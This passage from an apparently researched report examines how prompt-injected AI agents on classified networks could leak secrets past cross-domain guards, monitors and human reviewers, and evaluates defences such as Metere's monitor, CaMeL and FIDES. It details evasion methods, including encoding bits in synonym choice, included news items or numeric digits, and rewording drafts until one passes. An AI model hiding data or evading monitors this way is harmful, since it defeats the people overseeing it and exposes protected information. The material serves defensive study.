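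Liang and colleagues then linked many such choices to reconstruct users' questions. The attack scored 0.89 for the concepts in a question, using about six probes for each, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy with completeness. Four existing defences changed the scores by less than 0.03, which is unsurprising because they look for hostile instructions or private data. The researchers' own defence cut the score to 0.39 by fetching the same set of pages for every task and letting the agent choose among the copies.

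Copying news articles in bulk to a secret network has much the same effect as that defence. A foreign website's operator can see what the staff download but not which article the analyst's agent opens. The protection would be weaker if the agent could query a partner's database directly, because the partner could see which records the agent requested and in what order.

### Metere's monitor

Metere's monitor is a program that checks, and if necessary alters, everything an agent sends. He assumes that an attacker has already hijacked the agent, knows how the monitor works and can choose any way to hide data. He also assumes that the attacker has not taken over the computer that runs the monitor.

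The monitor passes text through ten stages. Some look for signs of hidden data, some rewrite the message to destroy any hidden data, and some limit how often and how fast the agent can send. The monitor also keeps a running estimate of how many hidden bits might have gone to each destination, and it can delay or block messages when the total grows too quickly. Images and sound go through separate filters, unless they have a digital signature from a source the system's owner approved in advance.

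To test the monitor, he wrote 15 programs that hide data, each with a matching program that tries to recover it. Each test hides a random string of bits, sends the message through the monitor and compares what comes out with what went in. If *X* is a bit that the attacker sent and *Y* is the bit that the receiver recovered, the remaining capacity is their mutual information:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

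The sum runs over the four combinations of sent and recovered bits. The result is 1 if the sent bits are evenly random and the receiver gets every one right, and 0 if the receiver's output is unrelated to what the attacker sent. Metere does not rely on accuracy alone because a receiver who guesses may get 48% right in a short test, which would make a closed channel look slightly open.

| Where the data was hidden | Result |
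|---|---|
| Invisible or look-alike characters, text-direction marks, order of data fields | Removed, even in the default setting |
| Spaces, punctuation, synonyms, blocks of encoded data | Flagged in the default setting, removed only in the strictest one |
| Gaps between messages | Removed if messages go out at fixed intervals |
| Small changes to pixels, order of a set of images | Removed |
| Sounds too high or too quiet for people to hear | Removed |
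| Average brightness of an image | Limited to 3 bits per image |

Brightness is the exception because forcing all images to the same brightness would ruin them. The monitor rounds each image's brightness to one of eight levels, which leaves log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image. Rounding to two levels would leave one bit. An attacker who sent one bit per image succeeded with either setting. Metere also notes that an agent can always signal one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

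The zeros apply only to the attacks he tried. Mutual information between the sent and recovered bits measures only what one decoding program recovered, so a better program might recover something where his recovered nothing. He acknowledges that slightly larger pixel changes than the ones he tested would get the data past the default image filter. He designed both the attacks and the defence, and his company includes the monitor in its product. Independent researchers could check the work by adding their own attacks to his test suite.

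The synonym results are the most relevant to the port summary. The monitor replaces each word in a known group of synonyms with one standard word, so the agent's choice among them no longer carries data. It can't do this for choices its rules don't cover, such as which fact comes first in a paragraph. In a further stage, a second language model rewords the whole message. This should remove many more of these choices, but Metere left it out of the measurements because its output varies from run to run. The message could also hijack the second model, and if that model is unavailable, the message goes through without rewording.

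The fixed schedule of the weekly summary already limits the timing channel. If the summary goes out every Friday regardless of what the agent does, the adversary learns nothing from the release time.

### Which secrets fit in 32 bits

Suppose, for illustration, that a hijacked agent can hide 32 bits in each released summary, the length of the secrets in *TrojanStego*. It could do this by making 16 choices, each among four wordings. Nobody has measured the actual figure for an agent on a secret network.

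| Secret | Bits | Summaries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the Americans have a source in the port authority | 1 | 1 |
| The date of an operation in the next year | 9 | 1 |
| Which of 1,000 known employees is the source | 10 | 1 |
| A place on Earth, to within about 10 metres | 43 | 2 |
| An encryption key | 256 | 8 |
| A sentence of 100 characters, uncompressed | 800 | 25 |
| A document of 30,000 bits, uncompressed | 30,000 | 938 |

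At one summary a week, leaking the encryption key takes two months and leaking the document takes about 18 years. Even compressed to a quarter of its size, the document would take more than four years. Stealing large amounts of data this way is therefore unrealistic unless the adversary has hijacked many agents or can hide much more in each message.

Errors make the key harder to steal than the table suggests. The best single-answer success rate in *TrojanStego* is 87%, which gives about a 34% chance that all eight pieces arrive intact. At 56%, a typical rate for unfamiliar prompts, the chance is about 1%. If sending each piece three times gave a 97% success rate per piece, the chance would rise to 78%, but the transfer would take 24 weeks. An analyst's agent may also have no access to encryption keys, because ordinary intelligence work doesn't require them.

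The secrets most at risk are the answers to questions the adversary already knows to ask. The name of a source might take 100 bits or more to spell out, but if the adversary has a staff list, the agent need only send the source's position on it. Language models also reduce the amount of data that has to leave, because an agent can read 200 reports, work out the answer and send only that. The Trojan horse that worried Bell and LaPadula could copy a file but not understand it.

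### Whether a hijacked agent would use a covert channel

The usual objection is that a hijacked agent would rarely need to hide anything. In the port example, a true and relevant sentence may get past the analyst undisguised and give the adversary far more information than 32 bits could. None of the published leaks from commercial products described in the previous section depended on steganography. An attacker will probably try the simplest route first, so covert channels matter mainly where people check outgoing text well enough to stop a plain leak.

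The objection is also right that many attempts would fail. The planted article would have to explain the code to the agent, which would make the hidden text longer and easier to notice. Anyone who found it would know what to look for in past summaries. The model would have to encode the message while doing its normal job, and small models lose track of much simpler plans, like the split key in the Silent Egress experiment. If the analyst rewrote a paragraph, she might destroy the message without knowing it was there.

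These difficulties are smallest for the shortest secrets. An agent can signal a yes-or-no answer by including or leaving out a harmless news item, without choosing synonyms carefully. A cross-domain guard that searches for forbidden words would find none, and the analyst would at most notice a slightly odd editorial choice.

The adversary might still misread the result. If the item is missing, he can't tell whether the answer is no, the analyst cut the item for length, or the agent never opened his article. He could plant the question several times with different signals, but that would make discovery more likely.

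## What cross-domain guards check, and why they may miss an agent's leak

The port analyst's summary, including anything a hijacked agent has put in it, can reach the coalition network only through a cross-domain guard. Governments designed guards to stop leaks, including leaks by software that works against its user. But a guard also has to let approved reports through, and software can't reliably detect whether a paragraph of ordinary prose reveals a secret. Governments leave that judgement to the person who reviews the text.

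### Access, transfer and multilevel systems

Adam lists multilevel systems as a third type of cross-domain solution, alongside access solutions, which show a low-side desktop on a high-side screen, and transfer solutions, which move data. A multilevel system stores data of several classifications together, usually in a database or file store, and shows each user only the items their clearance covers. Agencies usually connect it to a transfer solution that can regrade items, which means changing their labels so they can go to a less secret network.

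The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019, last revised 2021) says multilevel systems are so complex that it is very difficult to show they are secure. Australia had authorised none at the time. Governments more often run a separate network for each level and connect the networks with transfer solutions. The guide defines a guard as a relay that filters data, typically data leaving a network. People sometimes use "guard" and "transfer solution" interchangeably, but the guide warns that a guard alone may lack some protections of a complete transfer solution.

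Access solutions send keystrokes to the low side, although they seem the safest type because no files move. Adam says they account for the largest number of units in use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that users may enter information in the wrong domain, by accident or on purpose. A person would have to retype a page to leak it this way, but an agent that could operate the keyboard might do so in seconds. The text would not pass through the filters that inspect file transfers. Neither Adam nor the Australian guide discusses agents in such sessions. A rule that only people may use these sessions would close this route.

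### One-way devices

A data diode is a piece of hardware that lets data travel in one direction only. It might have a light source at one end of a fibre and only a sensor at the other. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, that diodes can let data into a classified system while preventing any export. A diode that points toward the more classified system uses hardware to enforce Bell and LaPadula's rule against writing down. An attacker who hijacks an agent behind it still can't send data back through the diode.

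Many networks need traffic in both directions. For these, the Australian guide recommends physically separate upward and downward paths, often built from a pair of diodes, with different filters on each. The port summary takes the downward path. The diode on that path stops anyone on the coalition network from sending data back up it, but has no effect on what the summary contains.

Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution FAQ* claims that American rules require one-way hardware for all data going to or from a "high threat network", such as the internet or an unclassified government network. Owl sells this hardware, so this is a vendor's account. Even if the claim is accurate, the rule may not cover a link between two secret networks, such as the analyst's and the coalition's.

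### How a guard inspects a file

A guard blocks everything by default and passes only what its rules permit. NIST's controls and the Australian guide describe similar checks, which for a report on its way down would include these:

1. **Source and destination.** The guard confirms which system or account sent the file and where it is going.
2. **File type.** It compares the file with the specification of a permitted type instead of trusting the file's name.
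3. **Rebuilding.** It takes the file apart, discards anything that doesn't belong in that type, and builds a clean copy.
4. **Label.** It compares the file's classification with what the destination may hold.
5. **Words and patterns.** It searches for terms on a list that administrators maintain, and for hidden content.
6. **Volume.** It raises an alarm or blocks traffic if the size, number or type of transfers passes a threshold.

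Rebuilding is the strongest of these against data hidden in a file's structure. NIST calls conversion to a standard format one of the most effective ways to stop large classes of exfiltration. Conversion can remove comments, invisible text and embedded images. But according to the Australian guide, the aim is to produce a file with different binary content and the same business information. A secret that the agent has stated in a sentence is part of that information, so rebuilding preserves it.

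NIST also tells organisations to stop encrypted data from bypassing the filters, for example by decrypting or blocking it. The same applies to encoded data that the filters don't recognise. The guard should therefore reject a block of scrambled characters in the middle of a report. But if an agent hides data in its choice between ordinary synonyms, the guard receives normal English with nothing to decrypt.

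The label check relies on the judgement of whoever wrote the label. Once the agent has read the secret report about the port, the label rule requires an American-only label on its context window. If the guard applied that label to everything the agent wrote afterwards, it would block every summary meant for the coalition. So the draft needs a lower label, which amounts to a judgement that it contains nothing restricted. The agent may propose that label and the analyst may accept it, and the draft then passes the check because its label matches its destination.

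When a file fails a check, NIST lets organisations choose whether the guard blocks it, removes the offending part, changes it or quarantines it. This choice matters more with an agent than with most senders, because if the guard only rejects a draft, the agent can reword it and try again until one version passes. The Australian guide says failed transfers shouldn't give users security-related feedback, but an agent may learn enough from the rejection alone. If every rejected draft goes to a security officer, repeated attempts are easy to notice.

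People carry some data between networks on removable media. *Birds of a Feather*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories (Bachicha, 2022), counts this "sneakernet" as a transfer method. The Australian guide warns that such procedures may lack content filtering and detailed records. For manual exports from secret and top-secret systems, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) calls for extra checks, such as checking digital signatures and searching all text for keywords. Anything that fails goes into quarantine until someone reviews it.

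### Human review before release

Rules for software work best on structured data, such as a form with fixed fields. NIST defines unstructured data partly as data whose structure doesn't help in writing rules about its classification, and it counts ordinary written text as unstructured. Where software can't make the whole decision, NIST allows human review to replace or supplement automated filtering.

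The Australian guide requires reviewers to know the subject they are approving, including how sensitive it is and whether it is appropriate to release. The review software should also show them any hidden content. The guide warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they can get worse as the material becomes longer or more frequent. It gives no figures for either effect.

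Under the US Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), officials authorise each flow of information between domains after weighing the need for it against the risk. Everything that crosses must also have correct markings. A weekly summary for the coalition would need authorisation once, and each issue would then go through review. A hijacked agent exploits that authorisation, because the route is already open and a summary is due every week.

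In the port example, the analyst reviews a draft her own agent wrote. Her agency might add a second reviewer who specialises in what foreign partners may see. This reviewer would know the disclosure rules better than she does, but would be less likely to recognise a sentence from a report that only a few analysts have read.

### Raise the Bar

The National Security Agency (NSA) has an office that sets American requirements for cross-domain solutions and oversees their testing. The office's strategy for improving them, Raise the Bar, covers every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information, as well as those for export, according to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*.

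Adam says the NSA updates the requirements each year to address new threats and flaws. A laboratory assesses all of a new guard's features, including those the customer doesn't plan to use. If the maker changes the guard later, testers examine the changes. They may also test the guard at the site where an agency will use it. After that, the guard needs regular patches and a new accreditation every year. Adam estimates that a completely new guard takes two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars.

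Guards that pass can go on the NSA's baseline list, and the Department of Defense requires its agencies to choose from that list unless nothing on it meets their needs. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* announces one such guard, which joined the list after months of laboratory tests. It handles Microsoft Office and PDF files as well as structured data, so a guard can meet the American requirements and still accept free text.

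The detailed American requirements are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they mention AI agents. The NSA keeps its standards on Intelink, a set of government networks, and Adam's slides give only the titles and purposes of the main documents. Australia publishes general principles but supplies more specific controls on request. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has also issued a framework for moving data between environments with different security levels.

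NIST's public catalogue has a control for covert channels, SC-31, which requires organisations that adopt it to identify possible storage and timing channels and estimate the most data each could carry. Optional additions call for testing which channels an attacker could exploit, reducing their capacity to a chosen limit, and measuring that capacity in the working system. Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* reproduces NIST's advice that the analysis is useful for cross-domain systems. But CSF Tools' *SC-31* shows that the control is not in NIST's standard sets for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so an organisation has to add it. Adam lists a separate set of controls for cross-domain solutions, which may add SC-31.

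Even a thorough analysis would not reduce a covert channel's capacity to zero. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data among valid data, and that a cross-domain solution handling complex data types can therefore only reduce the bandwidth of covert channels.

### Why a guard might miss an agent's leak

The argument that guards may miss leaks by hijacked agents rests on five premises:

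- Filters recognise listed words and known formats, and an agent can state a secret in other words.
- Reviewers judge whether a text looks releasable, and they trust that a cleared person chose its contents.
- Agents produce more text, so reviewers have less time for each item.
- An agent may use its user's account, so the logs show an authorised person doing ordinary work.
- Some leaks stay inside one security domain and never reach a guard.

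**Paraphrase.** The premise about filters has the best support. The Australian guide, written before AI agents were common, says that a list of forbidden words will not by itself stop deliberate exfiltration. Suppose the secret report says that a clerk in the port authority expects dredging to stop in May. The word list might contain the clerk's name and the report's codename. If the agent writes "Dredging will probably stop in May", it uses neither, but the port authority can still tell that someone has revealed an unannounced decision.

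A human insider could paraphrase the report just as well, but the adversary in the port example doesn't have one. Hijacking an agent on a network he can't enter gives him a tool that can read the report, pick out the useful fact and word it to look harmless.

**Trust in the author.** The premise about reviewers is harder to support, because the Australian warning concerns hidden content and the sentence about dredging is in plain view. A reviewer would probably ask whether the partners are allowed to know about dredging, and they may well be. She also needs to ask where the agent learned about it. A human author can usually tell her, but the instructions that hijacked an agent may also shape its answer, so she would have to check the source herself.

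Checking sources this way takes more time if agents produce more summaries. If tracing a sentence to its source takes two minutes, a 20-sentence summary takes 40 minutes. A reviewer could do that once a week, but ten summaries a day would take six hours and 40 minutes, nearly all of her working time. An agency could limit releases to what its reviewers can handle, though it would then lose much of the speed it wanted from agents. It is not publicly known whether agents have increased the number of releases on any secret network.

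**Identity.** Whether a guard can tell an agent from a person depends on how the agency sets up its agents. The contractor's agent on NIPRNet reportedly used the contractor's own login, and agents that work this way leave records that look like a person's. But under a NIST control, a guard identifies the source of each transfer, whether that is an organisation, system, application, service or individual. If the agent had its own account, the guard could send everything the agent wrote to stricter review. This would fail if the analyst pasted the agent's text into her own file, because the guard would then record her as the sender.

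The Australian guide also recommends software that learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm about large changes. It would probably flag an agent that suddenly sent hundreds of files but miss one that added a sentence to a summary due that day.

**Leaks inside one domain.** A guard can't inspect a leak between two people on the same network, because the data never crosses a boundary. Collins (2026), in *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield*, recounts a warning from Ron Wilcom of the technology firm Clarity Business Solutions about AI systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. If the search doesn't strictly enforce classification, it can retrieve a document that the user isn't cleared to read.

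This premise does not always hold either, because a compartment may have its own enclave, a smaller security domain inside a larger network, with a guard at the edge. The Australian guide's example is an area within a secret network reserved for Australian citizens. Emails leaving that enclave would have to go through the guard, but emails between two teams that share a database outside any enclave would not.

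### The case for trusting guards

The strongest reply is that multilevel security was invented to deal with hostile software. Bell and LaPadula, and the engineers who built on their work, assumed that a program might act against its user. The Australian guide's list of threats includes an attacker on the low side who passes malicious software up to the high side so that data leaks back down. An attack that uses malicious text instead follows the same pattern. The guide adds that the source of a threat is unlikely to matter, because a cross-domain solution should resist all threats. On this view, a hijacked agent is another Trojan horse, and a guard that treats every sender as hostile needs no special knowledge of AI.

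This reply is right about the parts of the system that enforce rules without reading for meaning. A diode works the same way whether the software behind it is a virus, a Trojan horse or a hijacked agent. The rule against writing down is safe because it ignores content, but release is an exception that depends on someone's judgement of the content. A Trojan horse in the 1970s could also have tried to slip a secret into a report, but its author would have had to decide in advance which secret to take and how to disguise it. An agent can make both decisions on the spot, which makes this old weakness much easier to exploit.

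Guards also let through only a few services, such as email, messages and file transfer, and don't forward ordinary network traffic. Adam contrasts them with firewalls, which control traffic that normally flows, while a guard opens a path that is normally closed. These limits would stop most of the civilian attacks that use web addresses. They help less against an agent that writes reports, because such an agent produces email, messages and files.

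A third objection concerns strict formats. NIST describes filters that accept only fully enumerated formats, where designers have listed what each field may contain. The filters can limit field length, ban special characters and check values against a permitted range. A message in such a format might hold a ship's identity, position and speed, with no space for a sentence about a port.

This objection is strong, but a strict format limits only how much each message can carry, so an agent could still leak data across many messages. Suppose an agent fills in a position report every minute, and the last digit of the longitude is finer than anyone needs. If the agent can choose that digit freely, each report can carry log₂ 10, or about 3.3, hidden bits. That is nearly 4,800 bits a day, and a 256-bit encryption key would take 78 reports, or a little over an hour. The guard can stop this by rounding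 the position. Having software copy the position directly from a navigation instrument also stops it, because the agent no longer chooses the digit.

If a one-way device lets a secret network import data but not export it, an agent on that network can't leak anything through that link. But the network also can't send the coalition its weekly summary, so someone will carry the summary across by hand or retype it.

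### Free text and fixed formats

The argument holds best for free text that leaves a network regularly, and it fails for several other kinds of traffic:

| Traffic | What a hijacked agent can vary | Would a guard probably miss a leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Import only, through a diode | Nothing that goes down | No, because there is no downward path |
| Fixed-format messages copied from instruments | Nothing | No |
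| Fixed-format messages that an agent fills in | Choices among permitted values | Possibly, for short secrets or frequent messages |
| Free-text reports with close human review | Facts and wording | Sometimes, especially for one plausible sentence |
| Free-text reports with hurried review or none | Facts and wording | Often, if the agent avoids listed words |
| Messages inside one domain | Almost everything | The guard never receives them |

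These judgements are inferences from how guards work, and they assume that the agent obeys the planted text. Current models may rarely do so, in which case the weaknesses of guards would matter less.

The table leaves out what happens after a release. The Australian guide warns about cascading connections, where the receiving network is itself linked to less secure ones. A reviewer might approve a sentence for the coalition's secret network without knowing that it passes some reports to a less secure network. The adversary would then need access only to the last network in the chain.

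### The port summary at each check

The second column of this table shows how the checks handle a summary to which the agent has added its sentence about dredging. The third shows how they handle a summary without that sentence, in which the agent has encoded the same fact through its choice of words.

| Check | Plain sentence | Coded wording |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised route | Passes, since officials have approved a weekly summary | Passes |
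| Sender's account | Passes if the agent works under the analyst's name | Passes |
| File type and rebuilding | Passes, since rebuilding keeps the text | Passes unless the guard also rewords the text |
| Label | Passes if the analyst marks the draft for the coalition | Passes |
| Forbidden words | Passes unless it uses a listed name or codename | Passes |
| Volume | Passes, as one short file a week is normal | Passes |
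| Analyst's review | May fail if she asks where the fact came from | Probably passes, unless she happens to rewrite the text |

If the agent had put the fact in invisible characters or in a comment, the rebuilding stage should have removed it, but that stage doesn't affect the two versions in the table. The automated checks work as designed on both, since the file has the right type, label and destination.

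The analyst can catch the plain sentence more easily than the coded one. She reviews only one summary a week, so she can spend 40 minutes tracing all its sentences. If she searches the open-source library for news of the dredging and finds none, she'll know the fact came from somewhere else. She would then look through the secret reports, find the American-only one, and delete the sentence. But if she is in a hurry and the sentence matches what she already believes about the port, she may leave it in. She has read the secret report herself, so the fact will seem familiar, and she may forget that it has never been public.

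The coded version is much harder to catch, but it could carry far less.

### What a test would have to show

Neither NIST's controls nor the Australian and American guidance reports a test of a guard on text from a hijacked agent. The NSA could have run such a test without publishing it, since Adam's outline of laboratory testing ends with briefings for the guard's maker and the cross-domain community. On the public evidence, the claim that guards may miss these leaks is an inference, best supported by the Australian agency's account of what filters and reviewers can't do.

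Researchers could test guards and reviewers by planting known secrets in a practice network, giving an agent hostile text, and sending its reports through a real guard to reviewers who don't know which ones contain leaks. They would need to count how often the agent tried to leak and how often the filters and the reviewers each caught it. They would also need ordinary human leaks for comparison. If reviewers missed secrets just as often in reports that people wrote, the agent's main advantage would be the number of attempts.

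In a contributed article for The Hacker News, Everfox chief executive Dave Wajsgras argues that defence agencies must control what enters a model, who may use it and where its agents connect. He recommends hardware-enforced protection and cross-domain technology, which Everfox sells, so the company stands to gain from his advice. The three controls he lists are sensible, but he offers no measurements of how well such products stop an agent's leaks.

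### Automated release

Software already releases some data without human review. NIST tells organisations to define filters for every situation where an automated decision is possible, and to use human review where it isn't. A position report in a fixed format, for example, can be released automatically. It is unclear whether agencies will also let software release prose, either because AI agents produce too much for people to read or because commanders want it sooner.

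Two American programmes bear on this question. The Pentagon has a pilot to use AI in its classification processes. According to Collins, the Air Force has made automated multilevel security a priority in its AI strategy, so that people with different clearances can work from the same system. Multilevel security mainly concerns who may see which data. It doesn't by itself let software approve a release, although a system that regrades items automatically would come close.

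There is a good case for letting a language model help with release, because it could compare each sentence in a draft with thousands of secret reports and with the public record, and flag any fact that appears only in the secret ones. A human reviewer with a few minutes can't do that. In the port example, this check might catch the sentence about dredging even though it contains no forbidden words.

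People would still need to review the flagged drafts. Suppose that one draft in 1,000 contains a leak, and that the model flags 90% of the leaks and 5% of the harmless drafts. Of 10,000 drafts, it would flag nine of the ten leaks and about 500 harmless drafts, so reviewers would see roughly 55 false alarms for each real leak. After a few weeks, they might approve flagged drafts almost automatically. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.5% would reduce the false alarms to about 50, which reviewers could handle, but the model might then miss more leaks.

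A model that approved releases alone could be hijacked by the text it checks, as could the rewording model in Metere's monitor. Instructions in the text can't make an ordinary word filter ignore its list, though such a filter may be crude. If an agency used a model only to stop drafts and kept the final approval with a person, a successful attack on the model would defeat only that check.

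## Defences that remove one of the three conditions

A guard or a reviewer sees an agent's text only after the agent has read both the secrets and the hostile article. Designers can act earlier by building the agent so that it never meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta at once. They can restrict the data it reads, keep outsiders' text away from that data, or limit where it can send information. Researchers have tested such designs on civilian systems, and the restricted agents usually got less useful work done. Nobody has published a test on a classified network.

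### Less data

An agent can't leak a file that it can't open, so the simplest defence is to give it only the files that one task needs and to withdraw access when the task ends. The Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand recommend this in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise credentials that expire when the task is complete and a fresh permission check for every request. If software checks an agent's permissions only at the start, an attacker may be able to use the old approval later. The guidance illustrates these risks with invented scenarios and doesn't measure how much narrow access helps.

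The Army already has a control of this kind. According to Air Force Times, its Ask Sage platform lets users restrict which Army data the models can reach.

How much it helps to limit an agent's access depends on how the agency divides the data. Suppose the port analyst's agent can open only the 40 secret reports about the port, instead of everything she is cleared to read. An adversary's article can no longer make it fetch reports about another country, but the adversary wants to know about the port, so the report he is after is among the 40. Dividing the data by marking works better. If an agent that writes for the coalition can open only reports the coalition may already read, it never holds the American-only report.

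Narrow access limits analysis, because analysts also use search to find unexpected connections, such as a shipping company that appears in reports from two regions. It also requires someone to choose the files for each task.

### Keeping hostile text away from the secrets

Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two language models. A planning model takes the user's request and calls the tools, but it never receives text from outsiders. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes that text. Software stores the quarantined model's answers under names, and the planning model refers to them by name without receiving their contents.

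Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of a user who wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague:

1. The planning model fetches the emails, which the software stores as item 1.
2. It asks the quarantined model to summarise item 1, and the software stores the summary as item 2.
3. It sends item 2 to the colleague.

An instruction hidden in one of the emails could make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, but it couldn't add a step to the plan or change the recipient.

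The pattern has a gap when the user's request relies on a detail from the untrusted text. If she asks the agent to send a report to the address in a partner's email, an attacker who tampered with the email has chosen where the report goes. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, closes this gap. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the planning model writes its plan as a short program, and an interpreter runs it and calls the tools. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks these records and allows or denies the call. The policy could stop the agent from sending a secret report to an address that came from an untrusted email.

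Accounts differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated jobs that Alizadeh and colleagues also used, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. But *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) points to substantially larger losses on tasks that depend on what the agent reads. These accounts are compatible, because a plan written before the agent has read anything works well if the steps are predictable, and poorly if each document determines what to look up next, as in much intelligence analysis.

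For such tasks, Costa and colleagues let the planning model learn a little about the untrusted text. The quarantined model must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no or a choice from a list. Hostile text can still make the answer wrong, but a yes or no carries only one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction.

On a secret network, a reader model with no access to secrets could turn each foreign article into a form with three fields: one of 20 kinds of event, a date in the past year and one of eight areas of the port. A second model, which holds the secret reports, would see only these forms, each carrying about 16 bits of information. But the second model would miss anything the form has no field for, and analysts often most want to hear about new kinds of event. Captured documents and intercepted messages are secret, but they would also have to go through the reader model because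 outsiders wrote them.

The pattern is also relevant to agents that pass messages to each other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes two agents that both receive planted text through their tools. CaMeL treats the text as untrusted data in both, so passing through a colleague's agent doesn't make it trustworthy.

### Closing the exits

Willison usually advises restricting the ways data can leave. Developers can limit the agent to approved destinations, stop the chat window from loading links and images automatically, and cap how often the agent may send anything. A list of permitted sites stopped every leak in the Silent Egress experiment.

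The Five Eyes guidance adds human approval before data leaves the network. It says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It also recommends limits on how much an agent can do in a given time, which would interrupt a slow leak made of many small requests.

An approved list is strongest for an agent that should never write to anyone but its user. The port agent also has to write to the coalition network, so that network is on its approved list and a hijacked agent would leak through it. The agency could send partners a form with fixed fields instead of a written summary, but the partners would lose the explanation that makes the summary worth reading. If the agency keeps free text, a monitor like Metere's can reduce the data hidden in its wording, but it can't stop a secret stated in plain words.

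### Information-flow control

The defences so far remove a condition permanently, even on days when the agent could safely have kept it. Information-flow control tracks what an agent has read and removes a permission only when the combination becomes dangerous. It works as follows:

1. Every item the agent can read carries two labels. One gives its secrecy, or who may read it. The other says whether an outsider could have written it.
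2. The agent's context window starts with the labels of the user's request.
3. Whenever the agent reads an item, the window takes the higher secrecy and the lower trust of the two. It never becomes less secret or more trusted until the session ends.
4. Everything the model then writes gets the window's labels, because nobody can reliably tell which part of the window influenced which word.
5. Before each tool call, software outside the model compares the labels with a policy, and allows or blocks the call.

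Costa and colleagues express secrecy as a set of permitted readers. When the agent opens an item, the context window's permitted readers become those who may read both the item and the window's existing contents. The agent may send the window's contents to a destination only if everyone who can read them there is in that set. A second rule lets the agent take a consequential step, such as sending a message or making a payment, only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision.

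Under the secrecy rule alone, planted text can still hijack the agent, but it can't make the agent send data to anyone who isn't entitled to it. If the port agent reads the hostile article and then the American-only report, only Americans may then read what is in its window, so the software refuses to queue the draft for the coalition, even if the draft looks harmless. The trust rule stops planted text from choosing the agent's consequential actions.

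The secrecy half applies Bell and LaPadula's rule against writing down to a context window, using the label *W* defined earlier for an agent that has read several files. Classified networks are well suited to it because their documents already carry markings. Costa and colleagues had to infer labels for their civilian data, since AgentDojo doesn't supply any. But a classification marking doesn't show whether a document can be trusted, so agencies would have to add a second label for trust to everything an agent can read, including records that staff copied from foreign websites years ago.

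The main drawback is that outputs drift towards the highest classification level. Suppose that 5% of the secret reports an agent reads are American-only, scattered at random. A context window holding 30 reports has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ chance, or about 79%, of containing at least one. If such agents wrote 100 notes a week for coalition partners, a person would have to review about 79 of them before release, even if only one or two contained American-only information. At 40 minutes each, the reviews would take about 53 hours a week.

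Some methods slow the drift toward more restrictive labels. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, stores an item outside the model's context window if reading it would raise the window's label. The model receives only a name for the item, which it can use to pass the item on without reading it. Costa and colleagues also describe a method by other researchers that identifies the items that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so that it gets a less restrictive label.

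### Tasks lost under label rules

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat program Slack. They paired the tasks with planted instructions and used GPT-4o for the main comparison. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, with the average across the four settings, and the number of attacks that succeeded in a separate test.

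| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES without the rules | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES with the rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

Label rules stopped every attack but halved the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed, and hiding items recovered only a little of the loss. The rules did the least harm in travel, where many tasks use tools that the policy permits even after the agent has read untrusted text. They did a lot of harm in banking, where many tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what a rule against acting on untrusted text is meant to block.

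Costa and colleagues say that most of FIDES's failures were by design, though their figures suggest that the model also caused a large share of them. FIDES completed only 60.6% of the tasks even with the rules switched off, partly because GPT-4o confused the names of hidden items. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same rules. Newer models may reduce the loss further, but they can't complete tasks that the rules forbid.

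The zeros depend on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels identified in advance where hostile text could appear. They also checked some cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks by hand and discounted them. Their formal guarantee covers data that the agent copies or rewrites, but not what an observer can infer from timing or from which tools the agent calls and in what order. It therefore doesn't cover Liang and colleagues' attack, which inferred an agent's task from the pages it opened. A stricter guarantee would stop the agent from using almost any tool at a lower secrecy level once it had read a secret.

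*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a similar system built for a different threat. A personal assistant holds someone's private records, and an outsider tries to get them through ordinary conversation, without planted instructions. In one attack, the outsider asked the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document. In another, the outsider asked it to delete the false entries from a list, which left only the true ones.

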